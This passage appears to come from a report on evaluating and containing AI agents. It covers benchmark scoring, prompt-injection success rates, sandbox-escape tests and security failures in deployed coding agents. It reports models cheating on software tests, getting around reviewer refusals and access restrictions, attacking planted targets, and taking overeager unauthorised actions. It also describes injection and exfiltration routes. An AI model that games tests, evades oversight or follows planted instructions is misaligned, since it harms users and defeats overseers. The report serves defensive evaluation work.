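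Evaluators can delete the later version history, block the network and read the agent's logs for signs of copying. These steps make the score more valid but the test less realistic, since programmers routinely consult a project's history and look things up online. As a compromise, evaluators can block specific answer pages and leave documentation available, but this works only if they know where the answers are.

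### Three estimates from one evaluation

When an agent exploits a test, evaluators have to decide how to score the attempt. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, faced this problem in June when it used a suite of software tasks to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time.

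METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It counts as cheating any attempt that exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on what METR does with such attempts:

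| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, even though the model and its attempts were the same. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the agent's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success measures the agent's ability to pass by any means, which is useful for assessing risk but is a different skill from writing the software.

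Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated would be neutral if cheating were equally common on all tasks, but here it left METR with no data on several long tasks that matter most for the estimate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high mostly because the remaining tasks can rule out so little.

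METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

METR also believes that the harness's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. Two laboratories could therefore apply the same scoring rule to the same model and still get different estimates.

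In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published newer METR results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and described these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes how METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers, who scored them, found none useful. A task scored by human judges has no hidden test suite for the agent to exploit, but judges may disagree about the same work.

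### Live, copied and offline websites

For web tasks, evaluators also have to choose which kind of site the agent uses. The purchasing clerk's agent could look up the valve on the supplier's live site, on a working copy that the evaluators host, or in saved pages, with no network connection.

| Test site | Realism | Repeatability | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Real layouts, logins and interruptions | Poor, because prices and pages change | The agent may find published answers, and its searches may reveal the tasks |
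| Working copy | Real clicks and forms, but no other customers or unexpected changes | Good, if evaluators reset the copy before each run | Evaluators can block the web, but answers may remain in the copy's own files |
| Saved pages | Low, because only recorded pages are available | Best, because the pages never change | No web search, but the model may have seen the pages in training |

If a price on a live website rises from €14.20 to €15.10, an agent that correctly copies the new price will fail against an old answer key. A working copy of the site avoids this problem and lets evaluators test people and agents under the same conditions. In the original study of WebArena, a benchmark built on such copies, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of tasks and people completed 78.24%. That agent is long out of date, but evaluators can still give a current one the same tasks from the same starting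 state.

Testing on saved pages can make a capable agent look worse than it is. If the clerk's agent uses the site's search box but the evaluators saved only the pages reached through the menu, the search will fail even though it was a sensible approach. On live sites, an agent could do real harm, and Anthropic withdrew internet access from some of its evaluations after incidents in 2026.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run the same agents on the same tasks in all three settings, so nobody can convert a score on a copied site into an expected score on the live one.

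The closest evidence compares different benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how closely two harnesses would agree in ranking the same models on the same tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement. Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, had the lowest agreement of nine benchmarks, at 0.151. CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce published research from its code, had the highest, at 0.852. Changes to the live websites might explain part of the gap, but the benchmarks also differ in tasks, models and harnesses. The Online-Mind2Web estimate is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

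To isolate the effect of the site, evaluators would have to copy it, run the same agents on the copy and the live site on the same day, and check the live answers by hand. A third set of runs on the live site, with known answer pages blocked, would help separate the effects of contamination and realism.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Chance can also produce a difference between two settings. Suppose an evaluator runs one model on the same 100 tasks through interfaces A and B. The model solves 40 tasks through both interfaces, 15 only through A, 7 only through B, and 38 through neither, so it scores 55% with A and 47% with B.

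The 78 tasks with the same result through both interfaces don't help decide which is better. If the interfaces were equally good, each of the other 22 tasks would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7, in either direction, is

$$p = 2 \sum_{k=15}^{22} \binom{22}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{22} \approx 0.13$$

If the interfaces were equally good, a split this uneven would occur in about one in eight such experiments. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 1 point in B's favour to 17 points in A's favour. The experiment shows neither that A is better nor that the interfaces are equal.

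To choose a larger sample, let $d$ be the share of tasks on which the interfaces differ, here 0.22, and $g$ the true gap, here assumed to be 0.08. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of tasks is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-g^2}\right)^2}{g^2} \approx 270$$

A 90% chance of detecting a real 8-point gap requires about 360 tasks. With 100 tasks, the chance is about 40%. If the real gap is 4 points, an 80% chance of detecting it requires almost 1,100 tasks. Many agent benchmarks are much smaller. Six of the nine that Hardy and colleagues analysed in most detail have 102 tasks or fewer.

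Repeating each task also helps, because an agent can solve a task on one run and fail on the next. *The Double Measurement Confound* includes an experiment with 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, in which changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks. But rerunning one setup unchanged moved its score by 0.133, or two tasks. The paper therefore presents its figures as estimates and does not test whether the harnesses differ significantly.

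Even 360 tasks would settle only whether A beats B for this model on tasks of this kind. To learn whether one model is better than another regardless of harness, evaluators need more harnesses. Hardy and colleagues worked this out for a benchmark with $t$ tasks and $h$ harnesses. They measure the reliability $R$ of a model ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. In simplified notation:

$$R = \frac{V}{V + N}, \qquad N = \frac{N_t}{t} + \frac{N_h}{h} + \frac{N_r}{t\,h}$$

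Here $V$ is the variation between models that persists across tasks and harnesses, and $N$ is the error. Within the error, $N_t$ comes from some models suiting particular tasks, $N_h$ comes from some models suiting particular harnesses, and $N_r$ is the remaining variation. Adding tasks reduces every source of error except $N_h/h$. If $N_h$ is twice $V$, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with two harnesses or 0.8 with eight, however many tasks there are.

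Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete systems, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models inside them. On Online-Mind2Web, adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because most of the benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses.

Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks helps if the aim is to rank models on varied work. Hardy and colleagues project that, with the same total number of tasks, reliability would rise from about 0.44 on one benchmark to 0.75 across all nine. Running the full set of nine costs more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of roughly 0.71.

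## Adversarial tests: attacks through web pages and files, and tests of the sandbox

Unlike ordinary benchmarks, adversarial tests involve a deliberate attempt to make the agent or its sandbox fail. Testers plant instructions in web pages and files to see whether the agent follows them, or they tell the agent to break out of its sandbox. Most published success rates come from the companies that make the models. Each rate depends on who the attacker was, how many attempts they had and which safeguards were running.

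### Where attacks enter and what they can reach

The interfaces differ in where planted text can enter, what the agent has the authority to do and how data could leave:

| Agent | Where untrusted text enters | What authority the agent holds | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Web pages, advertisements, comments, webmail | The user's logged-in accounts | Addresses it opens, forms, uploads, messages |
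| Shell | Downloaded files, code comments, project documentation, program output | Any program the sandbox lets it run, with the files and keys within reach | Any permitted network connection, or code it publishes |
| Fixed tools | Whatever the tools return, and tool descriptions that an outsider supplies | The credentials behind each tool | Any tool that sends data or saves it where others can read it |
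| Desktop | Anything on the screen, including documents, emails and notifications | Every open program and logged-in account | Any program that can send or upload |

Suppose the supplier's web page contains a hostile sentence. A browser agent reads it in the page's text, and a desktop agent reads it in a screenshot. A shell agent that downloads the page also gets the parts that human visitors never see. An agent whose price tool returns only a number never sees the sentence, but it would if the tool returned the whole page.

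Checking a tool for malicious code doesn't make its output safe. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes malware checks but still loads a poisoned README (a software project's introductory file) into the model's context. A tool that runs on someone else's server can also change after the user has approved it.

Anthropic warns that an attacker who influences a browser agent can exploit its ability to open URLs, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. For an agent with a shell, the routes out of the sandbox depend largely on the allowlist. A desktop agent can have a browser, a terminal and a mail program open at once, so text that arrives through one program can trigger an action in another.

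### Attack success rates by interface

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, its September model, reports that the model performed about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every prompt-injection test. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), simply calls it more resistant. However, the card reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models compared. Anthropic also warns that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also became more resistant to prompt injection.

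In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic breaks the results down by interface. Two of the tests use Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning. These are the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before acting:

| Interface | Source of the attacks | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
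|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade, optimised on the same scenarios against older models | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, in 13 scenarios | 0.18%, in 4 scenarios |
| Desktop | Shade, optimised directly on the test scenarios | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, in 1 scenario | 0.25%, in 1 scenario |
| Browser | Professional red-teamers, who are paid to find attacks | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts, in 11 scenarios | 0% |

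The coding and desktop safeguards were probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser safeguard was auto mode, which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

The attackers, scenarios and numbers of attempts differ between interfaces, so the table does not rank them by risk. Anthropic considers the test conditions favourable to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up they are targeting, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

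Comparing models within each test is safer, and it shows that resistance in one interface doesn't carry over to another. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45% of the time in coding and 0.82% on the desktop, close to the rates for Opus 5. In the browser they succeeded 29.7% of the time, eight times as often as against Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in coding and in the browser but worse on the desktop.

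For the older Opus 4.8, extended thinking lowered the attack rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. A developer who tests a model only as a coding agent therefore learns little about how it will handle hostile web pages.

VentureBeat reports an even larger difference between interfaces for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. On a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. The fall to 1 of 14 for Opus 5 looks like a large improvement, provided the scenarios and the attacker stayed much the same.

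Safeguards have improved along with the models. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts per environment. Against Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with the improved ones. That test used a different attacker from the 129-scenario test, so the two sets of results can't be read as a trend.

No attack succeeded in 1,290 attempts with auto mode, which is strong evidence but not a guarantee. If the attempts had been independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.23% at the usual 95% confidence level. But the ten attempts in each scenario resemble one another, and counting each scenario as a single observation raises the limit to about 2.3% of scenarios.

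Anthropic says the two layers of auto mode fail independently, because the probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions. The published results give only the combined rate, so they don't rule out a common cause of failure, such as a disguised attack that both layers miss.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 0.21% for Astra, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in outside content). The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so the rate is low partly because the model has learned to resist this particular attacker. The card doesn't give prompt-injection rates by interface.

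### Comparing models on Gray Swan's benchmark

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark comes closer to a common measure. AISI, its US counterpart and several model developers helped to build it. Competition participants tried to plant text that would make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make unintended payments. Testers then replay a selection of these attacks against new models in coding, tool-use and desktop tasks. The score is the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds.

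| Model | Who reports it | Attacks in the set | Safeguards | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1,130 | Off | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1,130 | Off | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 1,130 | Whatever the public service applies | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 1,810 | Not specified | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1,810 | On | 8.5% |

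Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both reports with rates seven points apart. The larger set, which adds attacks from a later competition, may be harder, or the settings may have differed. The safeguards also differed, in a way that should have favoured Astra. Opus 5 may well be the more robust model, but these figures don't show by how much.

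Another benchmark, LivePI, produced higher rates. Wizwand's May 2026 leaderboard, *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, lists five models with rates from 10.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 29.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). These models are no longer the newest, and the totals aren't broken down by interface.

### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who can try many times needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

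$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in Agent Red Teaming, an older Gray Swan benchmark, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the rate after 100 attempts would be $1-0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$.

Rounding alone could explain this gap, because a true single-attempt rate of 0.06% also rounds to 0.1% and would give 5.8% after 100 independent attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures for an earlier model that rounding cannot explain. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, while independent attempts at 4.7% would give about 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

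The formula's estimate is too high because it assumes that every scenario is equally vulnerable. Suppose that 7% of scenarios have a weakness that each attempt has a 1 in 70 chance of exploiting, and the other 93% can't be broken into. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%. But after 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has broken into about 76% of the weak ones, which is only 5.3% of all scenarios.

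The desktop test of Opus 5 shows the same pattern. The 0.54% rate comes from 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts at each would have broken about nine of them (66%). In the weak scenario, 7.5% of attempts succeeded, so an attacker with 200 tries would almost certainly get through. The average therefore understates the risk for a company whose set-up resembles that scenario.

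Unequal scenarios can only lower the success rate below the formula's prediction, but an attacker who learns from failures can raise it above that. If the chance per attempt starts at 0.1% and rises to 0.5% after 50 failures, the chance of success within 100 attempts is 26%, compared with the 9.5% the formula predicts. Both effects can occur in the same test, so a result below 9.5% doesn't mean that the attacker learned nothing.

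An attacker can also make many attempts at once by planting text on a public page. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying the text, the attacker will divert ten of them on average, whether or not the successes are independent.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Replaying old attacks makes models easy to compare, but it underestimates attackers who can invent new ones, as the tests of the PIGuard filter showed. The 15 attempts in the IPI benchmark come from a list of existing attacks. A model that passes them resists methods that worked on other models, but its developer may have trained it to recognise some of those methods.

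The choice of attacks can reverse a ranking. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own results for three versions of GPT-5.6. Luna was the most resistant at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. Anthropic found the opposite order using Gray Swan's attacks. Luna was the most vulnerable at 43.9% within 15 attempts, followed by Terra at 30.4% and Sol at 20.0%.

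TechRepublic points out that such rates are not the probability of a breach in a real product. That probability also depends on how often the agent encounters hostile text, what it can reach and whether anyone notices. The tests of planted content also leave out attacks that arrive through the user, as when an employee pasted in the malicious prompt during a phishing exercise for Anthropic staff. Even designs such as CaMeL, which block some injected actions by construction, treat the user's input as trusted.

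### Testing whether an agent can escape a container

AISI tested the sandbox itself by making the agent the attacker. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues gave an agent a shell inside a container and asked it to retrieve a secret text stored outside. The container ran inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped the container was still confined.

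The researchers put a known weakness in each of the 18 scenarios, such as a configuration mistake or an unpatched flaw. They told the agent to escape but did not tell it which weakness was present. The original models had five attempts at each scenario and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

The leading models often escaped when the weakness was a common configuration mistake. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts on medium-difficulty scenarios. None of the original models solved any scenario at the two highest difficulty levels. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates that the hardest scenarios would take an experienced security professional one to two hours.

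The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so a test with a small budget can miss attacks that a persistent attacker could afford. Telling Opus 4.5 which weakness was present roughly doubled its success rate on the hard scenarios, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding the weakness.

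The result for the hardest scenarios was soon out of date. Marchand and colleagues later tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and it solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. It could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit, so the improvement may be due to the higher limit as well as the model.

Mythos Preview failed in 14 attempts. Each time, the sandbox stopped responding, typically because the agent had crashed it while trying to break out. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in a real deployment it would cut the agent off and draw attention.

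These results come from badly configured or unpatched containers with little monitoring, so they don't show how likely an agent is to escape from a well-maintained one. The researchers did not ask agents to break out of the outer virtual machine. They conclude that developers should consider plain Docker isolation insufficient by default. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a restricted container inside it.

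During development, models found four escape routes that the designers had not intended. The researchers closed them and then read the records of successful escapes to check for others. Without those checks, the researchers would have credited models with exploiting one weakness when the models had used another. The unintended routes also show that even security specialists easily leave gaps in a sandbox.

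### Ability and inclination

Tests that instruct an agent to escape can show that it is able to, but not that it would try during ordinary work. They can also underestimate ability if the agent is unwilling to escape. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5, but in 92.3% of its failures GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget. Some of those failures may be refusals, so 27% could understate its ability.

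To measure inclination, testers have to give the agent another task and leave an opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI ran several tests of this kind:

| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by a second model that reviews its commands | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
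| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI designed these situations to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are not estimates for normal use. It developed the test with planted targets after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, using some of the hardest problems in the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. Astra solved its assigned problem only 1.3% of the time.

Astra's zeros are encouraging, but the test with planted targets involved only two services, and OpenAI cautions that it is limited evidence about other tasks. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. A low score on an ability test does not prove that a model lacks the ability either, since OpenAI's monitors did not detect Astra underperforming when it was instructed to.

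Agents can also cause harm without an attacker or any attempt to evade restrictions. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Unintended outcomes, such as disclosing data or making an unauthorised payment, occurred in 18.8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for Astra. A policy of asking the user before certain actions reduced these rates to 8.0% and 3.0%. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

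## Deployed products: what their makers observed

Asking the user before a risky action helps only if the user reads the question. Agent makers can check this because their products record how people answer. Anthropic's May 2026 account of how it contains Claude includes some of this data and describes several failures its engineers had not expected. OpenAI has published comparable material about Codex. These observations come from real work and files, but the companies chose what to release, and outsiders have checked only part of it.

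### Three designs for three kinds of user

Anthropic contains Claude differently in each of its three main agent products, partly because it expects their users to understand different things.

| Product | What the agent can reach | What the user must understand | What usefulness is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers, plus any services the user connects | Very little about the container | The agent cannot open files on the user's computer or keep a workspace between sessions |
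| Claude Code | The user's files, shell and network, within the limits of approvals and the sandbox | What a shell command will do | Work stops for approvals, and the sandbox blocks tasks that need the network |
| Claude Cowork | The folders the user selects, plus any services the user connects | Which folders and services to connect | The VM takes time to start, and security software cannot see inside it |

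Claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. The purchasing clerk would have to upload the order file and save the corrected copy by hand. Anthropic faces the conventional security problem of protecting its own servers and keeping customers' sessions apart. Before launch, its engineers spent most of their review on the parts they had built around gVisor, which had already withstood years of attacks.

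Claude Code needs access to the developer's own machine to be useful. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic relied on developers being able to read such commands and judge the risk.

Cowork's users are office workers, and Anthropic did not expect them to judge whether a command that finds and deletes temporary files is safe, so it put the agent in a VM with its own kernel. The agent can see only the folder the user selects and a folder of Claude settings, but it can still damage the contents of the selected folder. Anthropic's comparison lists Cowork's reliance on the user as "N/A", which seems to understate it, because a user who connects the whole documents folder or a mail account is making a security decision.

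### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks of launch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because if 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful user approves 97. Codex has an optional feature, Auto-review, in which a separate AI agent examines each request, and its approval rate is even higher. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, 720 needed review and Auto-review approved 713 of them, or 99%.

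Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session the experiment replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked through them faster from the start.

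Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to supervise the whole task instead of each step, which works only if they notice when the agent goes wrong.

A sandbox reduces permission requests because the agent doesn't have to ask before running commands that can do no harm outside it. Claude Code's optional sandbox lets the agent read files, restricts writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. It cut permission requests by 84%, but that figure doesn't show whether users judged the remaining requests better. If a user refused 7 requests in 100 and the sandbox removed 84 harmless ones, the seven refusals would fall among the remaining 16, and the approval rate would drop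 from 93% to 56%. Anthropic has not published the approval rate for sandboxed sessions.

The 84% also applies only to people who use the sandbox. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an outside catalogue of deployed agents, says users have to switch it on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says sandboxing takes a lot of maintenance, because users must configure each new capability and because anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

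### Replacing the user with a classifier

Auto mode gives most approval decisions to a classifier, a second model that judges the agent's actions. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start in auto mode on every plan.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or tool output, which can contain planted instructions. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it would block. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, the quick answer alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the full process blocked 0.4%. But the longer reasoning also increases the number of dangerous actions allowed through.

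Anthropic reports that the full process missed 17% of overeager actions, hence the published figure of about 83% caught. An overeager action is one the agent takes to help the user but without authority, such as deleting branches on a shared server after a vague request to clean up old ones. The test contained only 52 such actions, of which about nine got through, so an approximate 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test excludes actions that nobody noticed.

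Other tests gave very different rates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test that used deliberately ambiguous requests about running computer systems.

| Cases | Who chose them | Number | Share that auto mode missed |
|---|---|---|---|
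| Real overeager actions | Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | Anthropic | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | Anthropic | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | Apollo Research | Not given | 7% |
| Ambiguous requests | Outside researchers | 128 scenarios | 81% |

The classifier changed between some of these tests, but the choice of cases probably matters more. A clearly dangerous command is easy to recognise. In most of the misses on the 52 real actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Ambiguous requests make this mistake more likely.

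Many of the risky changes in the stress test also never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without a check. Anthropic reasons that developers can review and undo these edits through version control. Version control offers less protection if the folder contains settings that another program applies to a live system before anyone reviews them.

The experiment with the paid testers also gives some evidence on whether layers of review fail together. The classifier stopped 937 commands, including 137 that the testers also stopped. It missed 116, of which the testers stopped 6 and missed 110. If the failures had been independent, the testers would have stopped about 16 of those 116. Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

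Anthropic compared real user sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so riskier work under manual approval may explain part of the difference. The percentages also don't show how often sessions in each mode were flagged. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who bypass permissions but arguably a step backwards for those who read every request carefully.

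### Trust that came too early

Several failures involved no escape from a sandbox. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people reported vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic, including three that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a settings file that could start a command, and Claude Code read the file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Opening a stranger's project to review a change could therefore run the stranger's code on the developer's machine.

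The permission system may have worked correctly after that point, but it started too late. Anthropic fixed this by ignoring a project's settings until the user accepts the trust prompt. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a project's own settings can also no longer switch on auto mode or bypass permission checks. Codex makes its settings folder read-only for the agent, even inside a project the agent is allowed to edit, so that the agent can't change the rules for its next session.

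In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions and asked the colleague to run it. One instruction told Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The colleague ran the prompt, so the malicious instruction reached Claude through its user. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The repeats show that this prompt worked reliably, but they don't measure how many employees would be fooled by a similar one.

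Claude had no reason to suspect the request, because it came from the user. Anthropic argues that a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same. The dependable defences were to keep the credentials where the agent could not read them and to block the outgoing connection. In August, Anthropic also instructed the auto mode classifier never to approve sending secrets or code outside, even at the user's request, though it can still miss cases.

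The prompt also caused some worry later, when staff posted it on the company's internal Slack for discussion and someone pointed out that other agents read Slack. Staff added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### An approved address with too many functions

Cowork's sandbox blocked most of the internet but had to allow connections to Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher disclosed that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this exception by getting Claude to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy that checked outgoing traffic let the files through, as designed, because they were going to an approved address.

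An allowlist of this kind checks only the destination's name. The service at that name may answer questions, store files, send messages and change settings, and may do so for every customer with an account. Approving the name approves all of these functions. Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a grant of capabilities, a stricter view than the reach calculation, which counts destinations.

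The same is true of the clerk's allowlist, which contains only the supplier's site. The agent needs to read a price there. If the site also accepts orders, reviews and attachments, the agent can use those too, and an attacker with an account on the site may be able to collect what the agent uploads. To allow only price lookups, the proxy would have to inspect each request to determine which function it uses and whose account it is for.

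Anthropic's fix is a new proxy inside the VM that intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the token issued for that session, so requests with an attacker's key fail. The proxy runs inside the VM because Anthropic's servers cannot tell a Cowork request from one sent by any other program. That placement is probably a drawback, because the proxy may not survive if the agent gains full control of the VM. Only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms are outside the VM's kernel and would survive that.

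Anthropic noticed that the proxy it wrote itself had failed, while standard components such as gVisor and the software that runs the VMs had not, so it recommends mature components. The advice is sensible, but it rests on one company's incidents, and the 2024 flaw in runc shows that widely used isolation software can fail too.

### What the VM hid, and why the loop moved out

The VM that confines Cowork's agent also keeps out the customer's endpoint detection and response software, which watches the programs on an employee's computer for signs of an attack. From outside, the VM looks like one program, and the software can't inspect the files and processes inside it.

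Administrators can use Cowork's event logs to reconstruct an incident but not to stop it. Companies whose rules require monitoring of every computer may find the logs insufficient. If the clerk's agent had changed a hundred orders, the security team might have learned of it only from the log or from the supplier.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's security team monitors the company's own use of Codex by combining alerts from endpoint software with Codex's logs. An alert shows that a process started or a file changed. The logs show the user's request, the agent's tool calls, the approvals and any blocked connections, which helps the team tell an attack from a mistake. Customers have to set this up themselves because Codex does not export such logs by default.

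Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop out of the VM to improve reliability. If the VM fails to start, Claude can still respond and help find the fault. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the VM, partly because some need to work with databases and other programs on the user's computer.

The VM still confines the code the agent runs, so Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal. But in the original design, no process outside the VM could grant the agent an exception, and the move gave up that advantage. Claude Code has such a process, and a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can get it to run a command outside the sandbox. The permission checks that now govern Cowork's access to connected folders and web pages could have similar faults.

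### Codex's defaults

Codex relies more on the sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a user's machine starts without network access and can write only to the project folder and temporary folders. It works freely inside these limits and asks before crossing them. Web searches return results from an index that OpenAI maintains rather than from live pages, but OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

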